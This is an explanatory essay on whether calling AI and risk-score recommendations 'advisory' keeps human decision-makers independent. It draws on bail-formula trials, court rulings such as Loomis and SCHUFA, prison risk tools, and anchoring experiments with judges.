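# Does labelling AI recommendations advisory preserve independent human judgment?

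## What independent judgment means and how influence is measured

Courts, hospitals and public offices use AI systems, and simpler scoring formulas, to help decide whom to release before trial, how to read a scan or which benefit claims to check. Usually a person makes the final decision, and the institution calls the system's output advisory because that person is formally free to reject it. According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, US states have made the risk scores in their criminal courts advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. An official comment in California Courts' *California Rules of Court* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that risk results are no "substitute for the exercise of judicial discretion" and that a court should not base a sentence on them alone.

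In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a court commissioner holds a short hearing soon after an arrest and chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, and cash bail. In 2017 the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that turns a person's age, criminal history and current charge into scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *PSA 2020 Q1* (2020) describes this as a recommendation that "may or may not be followed".

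Suppose a commissioner opens a file, sees a recommendation of cash bail at the top, reads the rest and imposes cash bail. Nobody required her to follow the recommendation, but whether she judged independently depends on which of three meanings of "independently" is intended.

### Authority, influence and error

In its plainest sense, independent judgment means having the authority to decide against the recommendation. The commissioner had that authority because no rule prevented her from ordering a signature bond. An advisory label fully establishes this authority, and anyone can check it by reading the rule.

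Independence can also mean that the recommendation did not influence the commissioner's decision, so she would have decided the same way without seeing it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) for the decision a person makes in a given case with the recommendation, and D(0) for the decision the same person makes in the same case without it. The judgment is independent in this sense when D(1) = D(0). We can observe only one of these decisions in each case, because once the commissioner has seen the recommendation, we cannot observe what she would have decided without it.

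Statisticians use a different definition, under which the person's errors are independent of the AI's if knowing that the AI got a case wrong makes it no more or less likely that the person got it wrong too.

A hypothetical case shows how the three can differ. A clerk enters one old conviction twice in an arrested man's file. The duplicate raises his score, and the formula recommends cash bail. Without the recommendation, the commissioner would have noticed the error and released him on a signature bond, but after seeing it she reads the file less closely and sets bail at $500. She had full authority to release him, but the recommendation influenced her decision, and her mistake and the formula's both come from the clerk's duplicate entry.

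Hiding the score from her would remove the influence. It would not guarantee unrelated errors, because she might read the same file and count the same conviction twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent as soon as voters do not affect one another. Shared evidence, shared training and shared assumptions push people towards the same errors even when they never speak. (The statistical idea has several versions of its own. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four.)

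The difference affects how many of the AI's mistakes a person can catch. In 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI might each be wrong 20 times. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong in about 4 cases, leaving 16 where the person is right and the AI is wrong. If a common source of error makes them both wrong in 12 cases, only 8 are left. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the shared errors look like agreement.

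The debate over advisory labels is mostly about influence, since nobody disputes that the commissioner has authority. Here, a judgment is independent if seeing the recommendation did not change it.

### Anchors and the anchoring index

Psychologists measured this kind of influence long before AI advice became common. An anchor is a number or answer that a person sees before making a judgment and that shifts the judgment towards it. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, give the example of estimating a car's value after hearing the salesperson's price. Most anchors in experiments are numbers, but some researchers have tested non-numeric ones. A printed recommendation of "cash bail" would be a non-numeric anchor.

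The standard measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first asked a calibration group, which saw no anchor, to estimate a set of uncertain quantities. From the spread of those answers they picked a low anchor (the 15th percentile) and a high one (the 85th). Other people then had to say whether the true value lay above or below one of these anchors before giving their own estimate. The anchoring index compares how far apart the two anchored groups end up with how far apart the anchors were:

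$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{typical answer after high anchor} - \text{typical answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

Jacowitz and Kahneman take the median as the typical answer, which keeps a few wild guesses from distorting the result. Other researchers use the mean.

Suppose two groups of judges read the same burglary file. One group first sees a suggested sentence of 12 months, and the other sees a suggestion of 36 months. If the first group's median sentence is 18 months and the second's is 27, the index is (27 − 18) / (36 − 12) = 9/24, or about 0.38. The index would be 0 if the medians were the same and 1 if they differed by as much as the suggestions did.

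If a third group sentences the burglar with no suggestion, the same division works for each anchor separately. Suppose that group's median is 20 months. The high suggestion then moved sentences 7 months out of a possible 16 (0.44), and the low one moved them 2 out of a possible 8 (0.25). The high suggestion therefore had more influence, a difference the combined index doesn't show.

A researcher can calculate this index without knowing the right sentence, which makes it useful for testing labels. They can run the exercise with and without the word "advisory" beside the number and see whether the index is lower with the label.

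### Weight on advice

The anchoring index compares groups of people. Researchers can also compare the answers one person gives before and after seeing the advice. They call this arrangement the judge-advisor framework, in which the "judge" is anyone who receives advice and has to decide. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces how work on AI advice adopted the framework from earlier research on human advisers.

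The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a judge first writes down 20 months, then sees an AI suggestion of 32 and settles on 23. The weight given to the AI's suggestion is (23 − 20) / (32 − 20) = 3/12 = 0.25, so the final answer combines 75% of the judge's first number with 25% of the AI's.

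*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) explains how to interpret the weights and when the measure is unreliable. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. A negative weight means they moved away from it, perhaps out of distrust. Many researchers clip values below 0 or above 1 back into that range, which can hide part of what happened. When the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined. The weight can also mislead when the first answer is very close to the advice. A judge who starts at 20 months, sees 21 and ends at 23 gets a weight of 3, even though the change is small and may have had little to do with the AI.

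For choices between categories, such as bail or no bail, researchers instead measure the fraction of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. This fraction is more informative when the right answer is known. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance |
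| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, which many authors also call automation bias. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance more loosely, as accepting incorrect advice, so a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-reliant. The table excludes her because she never changed her answer to match the AI's. Published rates of over-reliance can therefore differ just because researchers counted differently.

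Someone who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one has been influenced as much as someone who switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The first person has not judged independently, but most people would be glad of the change.

### Who answers first

All the measures in the table, and the weight on advice, require an answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. Whether that answer exists depends on how the work is arranged.

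In the AI-first order, the person sees the AI's recommendation before giving any answer. The Dane County commissioner, who has the recommendation in her file, works in this order. In the judge-first order, the person records an answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, call these the "dependent" and "independent-then-revise" sequences.

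Delayed disclosure falls between the human-first and AI-first orders. The AI's recommendation stays hidden for a while, or until the person asks for it, but the person doesn't have to commit to an answer first. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes one version with a 30-second wait and another in which the recommendation appears only on request. It groups both with human-first designs. For measuring influence, however, they belong with the AI-first order, because there is no record of whether the person formed a judgment before seeing the recommendation.

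The weight on advice cannot be calculated without a first answer. The judge in the earlier example chose 23 months after seeing a suggestion of 32. That same sentence gives a weight of 0.25 if she would have said 20 unaided, 0.5 if she would have said 14, and 0 if she would have said 23 anyway. Asking her afterwards what she would have said does not solve the problem, because by then she has seen the AI's number.

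Researchers can find out what similar people decide when they see no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for datasets that record no first answers. If 60 of 100 unadvised doctors disagree with the AI about a scan, but only 36 of 100 doctors who saw its advice disagree, then the advice changed, on balance, 24 of the 60 opinions it could have changed. The acceptance rate is 24/60, or 40%. This rate describes the group and does not identify which doctors changed their minds. It is also a net figure, so any doctors who turned against the AI's view after seeing it partly offset those who adopted it.

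Another solution is to have the same people do the task twice, some time apart. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images on their own, then again with AI help after a two-week break. The unaided estimates give a baseline for each person, but the comparison includes some noise because people often answer the same hard question differently the second time, even without advice.

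### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Institutions rarely collect any of this. They tend to have a log of recommendations and decisions, and the obvious measure from it is how often the two match.

A high match rate between a person's decisions and an AI's recommendations does not by itself show deference, because the two will often agree if both are usually right. Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases without contact, each is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in about 81 cases and both wrong in about 1, so they will agree about 82% of the time. If each is 95% accurate, they will agree in more than 90% of cases. If they share some of their errors, they will agree even more often.

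A low match rate does not prove independence either. If someone would have matched the AI in 30 of 100 cases on their own, but matches it in 50 after seeing its answers, the advice has changed at least 20 decisions, even though the person still disagrees with the AI half the time.

For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's answer given that their own answer was different. This excludes cases where the two answers already matched. The definition again requires knowing the decision-maker's own answer.

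Dane County is unusual in having the missing comparison. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners had the PSA in a randomly selected half of hearings and did without it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data from 1,891 of these cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it. When they had not seen it, their decisions matched what the formula would have recommended 69.9% of the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The rest of the agreement would have happened anyway, so the 75.5% figure alone could make commissioners look more deferential than they were.

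Without the recommendation, commissioners departed from the formula in 30.1% of cases, so the 5.6-point change means that the recommendation removed, on balance, a little under a fifth of those departures. It both increased and decreased the use of cash bail. The share of people who got cash bail rose from 43% to 52% where the formula recommended it, and fell from 15% to 11% where the formula recommended a signature bond. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, so anyone looking only at that total would have concluded that the commissioners were ignoring the PSA.

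The shift also varied across defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, Griffin and colleagues found that signature bonds fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the commissioner had the assessment. They still call the changes modest. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores and similarly concludes that such tools have changed bail and sentencing outcomes only a little, if at all.

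People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what an advisory label achieves. Some think the label is enough to preserve independent judgment, because professionals who know they may reject a recommendation do so when they see reason to. Others think that seeing a number influences people's judgment, whatever the number is called. Others want people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. And some doubt that influence is the right concern, since good advice should change people's minds.

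## The case that an advisory label is enough

The simplest position is that an advisory label is enough to preserve independent judgment. Someone who may reject a recommendation, and who has to answer for the result, has the power and a reason to think for themselves. They also tend to have information that the formula doesn't use. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, the Dane County commissioner may read the arresting officer's affidavit and hear from a defence lawyer about the person's family and job. A competent professional can treat the recommendation as one more piece of evidence and overrule it when the other evidence supports a different decision.

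If an advisory label is enough to preserve independent judgment, people who see a recommendation should decide much as they would have without it, and should change their decision mainly when it includes something they had missed. Courts and legislatures have written rules that depend on people behaving this way.

### How the law relies on the person who decides

The best-known American example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were "not intended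 to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when ruling out probation.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. The court disagreed. It ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must now carry a written warning that, among other things, the company keeps its method secret, the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and the tool was not designed for sentencing.

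The sentencing judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. That may well be true, since the other reasons for prison were strong, but no one can check it because the judge had already seen the score.

Requiring judges to give independent reasons doesn't settle whether their judgment was independent either. Suppose a defendant's record would justify anything from three to six years, and a high score moves the judge from four years to five. The judge can honestly list reasons for five years that have nothing to do with the score. Those reasons show that a judge could have reached the sentence without the score, but not that this judge would have.

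Two justices wrote separately about this weak point. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. This is a problem for the view that the label is enough, because a judge who doesn't know how COMPAS produces a score will find it hard to tell when to overrule it.

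Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation that has a human consider an automated score before a decision is made can therefore argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The right also has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

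The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because only SCHUFA could explain the score and it would not be required to.

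After SCHUFA, calling a score "advice" does not settle its legal status in the EU, which depends on how much the score influences the people who receive it. The evidence before the Court was that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is only an agreement rate, and a bank might have refused some of those applicants anyway. Neither "draws strongly" nor Roggensack's "rely" comes with a way to measure that influence.

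The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on that output. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

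Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that this kind of oversight fails in practice because it assumes an official has enough time to study each file, enough training to interpret a probability and enough support from superiors to contradict an expensive system. His more interesting objection is about blame. An official who overrules a high-risk rating has to write a justification, and if the prisoner then commits a crime, the official takes the blame alone. If the official follows a low rating and the prisoner commits a crime, people blame the protocol or statistical error.

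If an institution punishes mistaken overrides more than mistaken agreement, answerability gives people a reason to agree with the AI. This reverses one of the main arguments for the label, which is that answerability is meant to make people think for themselves. Martínez Cristóbal works from laws, audits and theories of bureaucracy, so he shows more convincingly that the incentive exists than how often people give in to it.

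### What the Dane County trial can show

The randomised trial in Dane County is the best field evidence that an advisory label is enough. Clerks numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the commissioner received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation only slightly more often when shown it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendation had little impact on human decisions.

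They also wanted to know whether the PSA reduced mistakes, which is harder to measure. One kind of mistake is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and court records show how often that happens. The other kind is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count mistakes of the second kind directly, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond.

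Randomisation gets around much of the problem. The two groups of defendants are alike except by chance, so the share who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both. Some of these people received a signature bond, and we can count them. The rest received unnecessary cash bail. If the first share is higher in one group, the second must be lower by the same amount:

$$\text{change in unnecessary cash bail} = -\,(\text{change in signature bonds with no new crime})$$

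In the published counts, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime without the PSA, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. This implies that unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Chance could easily produce differences this small, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

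They also estimated how the formula would have done on its own. Its decisions looked worse than the commissioner's, particularly if unnecessary cash bail counts as a serious harm. This supports the advisory label, since it suggests that someone who always followed the formula would have done worse than someone who felt free to depart from it.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives two reasons for caution. The first is that only one judge took part in the study. Nearly 1,900 cases are enough to measure one person's habits fairly well, but not to show how much other people's habits differ. A more deferential or more stubborn commissioner might have produced quite a different result.

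Their other concern is that the judge saw the PSA in only about half of the cases. Because people like to be consistent, the judge may ignore the PSA even when it is there, or may learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the cases without it. Either habit would shrink the difference between the two groups.

In Raji and Liu's simple model of the first habit, a judge starts following recommendations only once they have come with a large enough share of past cases. If that threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the recommendation in half the cases would find no effect, but a county that relied on this result and showed it in every case would find the judge following it every time. In their other models, judges can instead respond less after too many high-risk warnings or after seeing the tool make mistakes. The models show that a half-and-half trial can mislead, but they don't show that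 this trial did.

### Courts elsewhere, and a German bank

Other research on courts has produced results similar to Dane County's, though most of it is weaker evidence. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre reviews, people who saw an algorithm's prediction about a defendant changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases. In field studies, real judges often overrode the recommendations, and one of these studies found that the recommendations' influence declined over time. Dyevre finds no sign that judges use these tools as a substitute for thinking.

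Some of the effects it describes as small may not be small. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 30% of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio implies about 21% would with the tools, or about nine fewer people jailed per 100 defendants. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller, or other reforms introduced alongside the tools could have caused it. Dyevre also acknowledges that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

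Judges might be unusual, since their profession values independence. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied bankers instead in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. They trained an AI on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 experienced advisers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten loans. For each loan, the adviser rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and answered both questions again. The adviser had the final say, and earned ten euros if a randomly chosen recommendation turned out to be right.

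The advisers moved towards the AI's answers but did not simply copy them. Their final risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 0.93 levels, and their final investment recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 cases. The advisers were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 27 advisers, a modest loss of accuracy could have gone undetected.

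This is decent evidence that professionals with the final say keep some of their own judgment when they have a financial reason to be right. It is less relevant to a commissioner with a recommendation at the top of her file, because the study took two precautions that go beyond a label. The bankers committed to an answer before seeing the AI's output, and Yang and colleagues then showed them only its risk rating, holding back its recommendation to invest or not so that they would not just accept it.

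The human's final say also affected the bank's customers, who followed advice more closely when they heard that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. A further online experiment suggested that this was because a human adviser made people feel more comfortable, not because they expected better advice. So a human's approval can make a recommendation more persuasive to the next person without making it more accurate.

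### Why the Catalan override rate is hard to read

Critics of advisory labels often point to Catalonia, where prison staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, to be violent in prison or to break the terms of a temporary release. A short version uses ten items and gives a rating of low or high, while the full version uses 43 items and adds a medium rating. The staff member preparing the report can confirm the rating or change it.

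Prison officials rarely change the risk rating that the RisCanvi tool gives them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which officials disagreed with the tool in only 3.2% of cases. A prison official quoted in *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021), an article for the newspaper El País, put the figure at 1%, and *Automating (In)Justice*, an outside audit by Eticas, puts it under 5%. Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. Officers are free to change its automatic score but keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

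These figures do show that staff seldom use their power to override. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes in Loomis, expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that the tools don't account for. By that standard, 3.2% looks low.

Like any agreement rate, though, it doesn't measure how often RisCanvi changed officials' minds, because staff do not record their own rating before seeing the tool's. How often they would disagree with the tool unaided depends heavily on how common high ratings are. Suppose an official and a tool each independently rate 2% of prisoners as high risk. They will disagree in only about 4% of cases, because both rate nearly every prisoner as low risk. If each rates 10% as high risk, they will disagree in 18%.

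RisCanvi's ratings cover this whole range. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, found that most ratings were low. Among prisoners who did not go on to harm themselves, the short version wrongly rated only 1.2% as at high risk of self-harm. Among those who committed no violence in prison, the full version wrongly rated 21.5% as at high risk of violence. An override rate of 3% would be unremarkable for the first rating but rather suspicious for the second, and a single override rate for the whole system cannot distinguish the two cases.

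Staff also influence the rating before it appears. The tool takes some of its information from prison databases, but as Pascual explains, it also depends on assessments that psychologists, social workers and other professionals enter. An official who thinks a prisoner is impulsive has already put that opinion into the system, so some of her agreement with the rating may reflect her own earlier judgment. This could make the low override rate more reassuring, because human judgment affects the rating, or less reassuring, because an official's mistaken impression can be presented back to her as a calculated result.

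After the prisoner is rated, a judge or prison authority still makes the final decision on whether to let them out. A psychologist in the Catalan prison service told Pascual that a high rating may lead to a shorter leave or an electronic tag instead of a refusal. The override rate doesn't measure what the judge does with the report.

Agudo and colleagues find the low override rate worrying because the tool's high-risk ratings are often wrong. By their account, only about two in ten prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend, and staff don't see this figure when they use the tool. Staff should see it, but it doesn't prove that they should have overridden more ratings, because an official may have no way of knowing which two of the ten will reoffend.

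### Independence or disregard

Dane County and Catalonia seem to support opposite conclusions, but a weak effect on decisions does not necessarily count in the label's favor. One commissioner might study every recommendation and find that it adds nothing to what she knows, while another might never look at it. The tool would influence neither one's decisions, so both would be judging independently by the definition used here. But only the first would notice when a recommendation reflects something she missed. If the label protects independence by encouraging people to ignore the tool, the county gets no benefit from having bought it.

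The Dane County commissioner's decisions agreed with the PSA more often when it was in the file, so the commissioner did not ignore it entirely. But mistakes did not measurably fall, so the changed decisions were, as far as anyone can tell, about as good as the ones they replaced. This is neither the careful use that defenders of the label hope for nor the blind deference that critics fear.

Frequent overrides don't prove good independent judgment either. Dyevre describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. In another study, on sentencing, judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black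 defendants. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms, told Pascual that some people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject it when it conflicts with their prejudices. These people are using their authority, and when they reject the advice they are also resisting its influence, but few would want to protect that kind of independence.

A more basic problem is that none of this evidence isolates the effect of the label. The recommendation in Dane County was advisory whenever the commissioner saw it, so the trial measured the effect of seeing an advisory recommendation, not the effect of calling it advisory. RisCanvi's ratings are also advisory, yet Catalan staff changed about 3% of them, while the Dane County commissioner departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was in the file. The first figure covers risk ratings and the second bail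 decisions, but the gap is still hard to attribute to a label that both systems share. To isolate the label's effect, researchers need experiments that reword the same advice, or evidence from courts whose sentencing guidelines changed from binding to advisory.

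## The case that a number sways experts whatever its source

An AI's recommendation usually deserves some attention, so someone who moves towards it may have learned something from it. Psychologists can rule this out by showing people numbers that carry no information about the question. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped on 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the average estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped on 10 and 45% after it stopped on 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel numbers by 55, which gives an anchoring index of 20/55, or 0.36.

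The argument against advisory labels builds on results like this one. If a number that experts know to be meaningless still changes their decisions, an advisory label can hardly protect them from a number that might be right. The argument holds only if experts can be swayed in their own field, where they know far more than most people know about the United Nations, and even when they know that the number comes from a worthless source.

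### German judges, a student and a pair of dice

German trials suit this kind of test because the prosecutor ends by demanding a specific sentence. In 2001 Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler gave trial judges the file of a rape case, with witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant law. The judges had more than 15 years of experience on average. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, who asked for either 34 months or 12. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, as Mussweiler and his co-authors report:

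$$\text{anchoring index} \approx \frac{8}{34 - 12} = \frac{8}{22} \approx 0.36$$

Measured by the index, the student's number influenced the judges about as much as the wheel of fortune influenced people guessing about the United Nations, even though the judges were working in their own field and had a full case file.

A judge might still have assumed that someone had told the student what to ask for. Englich and Mussweiler, now working with Fritz Strack, therefore removed the human source in two experiments, which *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The file gave the prosecutor's demand as 3 or 9 months on probation, and participants read in the instructions that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They then took the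 role of the judge, and those who had seen the higher number gave longer sentences.

In the other experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice and writing the total on their own questionnaire. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. When asked, 79% said the number was not relevant to their sentence, but those who threw a 9 still gave longer sentences than those who threw a 3.

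The same researchers also tested sources that a judge might encounter. In one experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three. In another, a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Englich reports similar effects for both.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, reports these effects as Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two groups' average sentences, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much sentences vary within a group.

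| Source of the number | Participants | Low and high anchors | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student playing the prosecutor | 16 judges | 12 and 34 months | 0.92 |
| Journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | 1 and 3 years | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | 0.71 |
| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 0.80 |

These are large effects from small samples. For the 16 judges, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so that experiment alone can't rule out chance. The interval for the demand described as random only just excludes zero. The four results together are more convincing than any one alone, but they all come from the same small group of researchers.

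In *Moody experts*, Englich and Soder (2009) had 78 junior lawyers write about an event in their lives to put them in a happy or sad mood, then gave them a similar shoplifting case. The prosecutor asked for either 3 or 9 months, and the defence always asked for 1. With the higher demand, average sentences rose from 5.4 to 8.6 months among the happy lawyers and from 4.9 to 7.4 among the sad ones, which gives indexes of 0.53 and 0.43. But the demand came from a prosecutor, so a lawyer could reasonably have given it some weight.

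In a fourth experiment in Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high sentencing demand than for those who had seen a low one. This suggests that the number influences both the final sentence and which facts about the case seem important.

A high COMPAS score may itself bring to mind the reasons that a judge then lists as independent of it. The sentencing judge in Loomis said the score had made no difference, but most of the junior lawyers would presumably have said the same about the dice.

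### American judges and a house for sale

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes several experiments in which American judges decided hypothetical cases containing a number that should not have mattered. In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for someone badly injured in an accident with a delivery truck. Half of them first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly hopeless, and nearly all of them rejected it. The judges who ruled on it then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw it. The $75,000 figure lowered the average award by $367,000, which is 31% of the $1,174,000 gap between that figure and the other judges' average.

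Another experiment used a number that judges were legally required to ignore. The judges learned what the injured person had asked for in settlement talks, and the materials included a reminder that they could not use this information at trial. Judges who saw a demand of $175,000 awarded less than those who saw no figure, and those who saw a demand of $10 million awarded more. In a third experiment, bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a loan. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that the original rate was irrelevant, and the materials included this fact. Judges who learned that the original rate was 21% still set a higher rate than those who did not.

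The most dramatic result came from administrative law judges, who decide disputes involving government agencies. They considered the case of a woman whose supervisor had insulted her with racial slurs and then fired her. She mentioned a television court show in which someone like her had won damages. The median award was $6,250 when she gave no amount and $50,000, eight times as much, when she said the person had won $415,300. The index can be low even when the outcome changes this much. Here it is only about 0.11, because the television figure was so far from what the judges would otherwise have awarded.

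Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a house. Each agent received a ten-page booklet with all the information an agent would normally want, including a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900. Agents who saw the higher price gave higher valuations.

Most of these numbers could have been informative to the expert. A seller may know about the house's strengths, and a defendant who argues that a case is worth less than $75,000 may be signalling that the injuries are minor. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think only one of the earlier experiments on judges they review, the one with dice, used an obviously irrelevant number, and they wonder what the participants thought the dice were for. The claim that numbers sway experts whatever their source therefore depends heavily on that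 experiment, which tested a few dozen German lawyers.

### How a number could sway an expert

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their explanations imply different things about an advisory label. A judge who has read a burglary file might have a sentence of about 20 months in mind, then see an AI recommendation of 36 months labelled "advisory".

She might ask whether 36 months could be right and recall facts that would justify it, such as the burglar's earlier convictions. Those facts are still on her mind when she chooses a sentence. Mussweiler and Strack call this selective accessibility. It implies that labelling the number advisory will do little to reduce its influence, since she considers the 36 months whether or not she has to follow it. Asking her for reasons why 36 is too high should help more. Telling her to think harder could backfire, because she might recall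 even more evidence that fits the number. Englich and Soder's mood experiment tested this idea, since people in a sad mood tend to think more thoroughly. Among participants with no legal training, only the sad ones showed anchoring, while the junior lawyers showed it in either mood.

Tversky and Kahneman had a simpler explanation, called insufficient adjustment. The judge starts at 36 months and moves down until she reaches a sentence that seems acceptable. She stops at 30 if she would accept anything from 15 to 30 months, and she has no reason to move if 36 seems acceptable. The advisory label may remind her that she can move, but it gives no guidance on how far.

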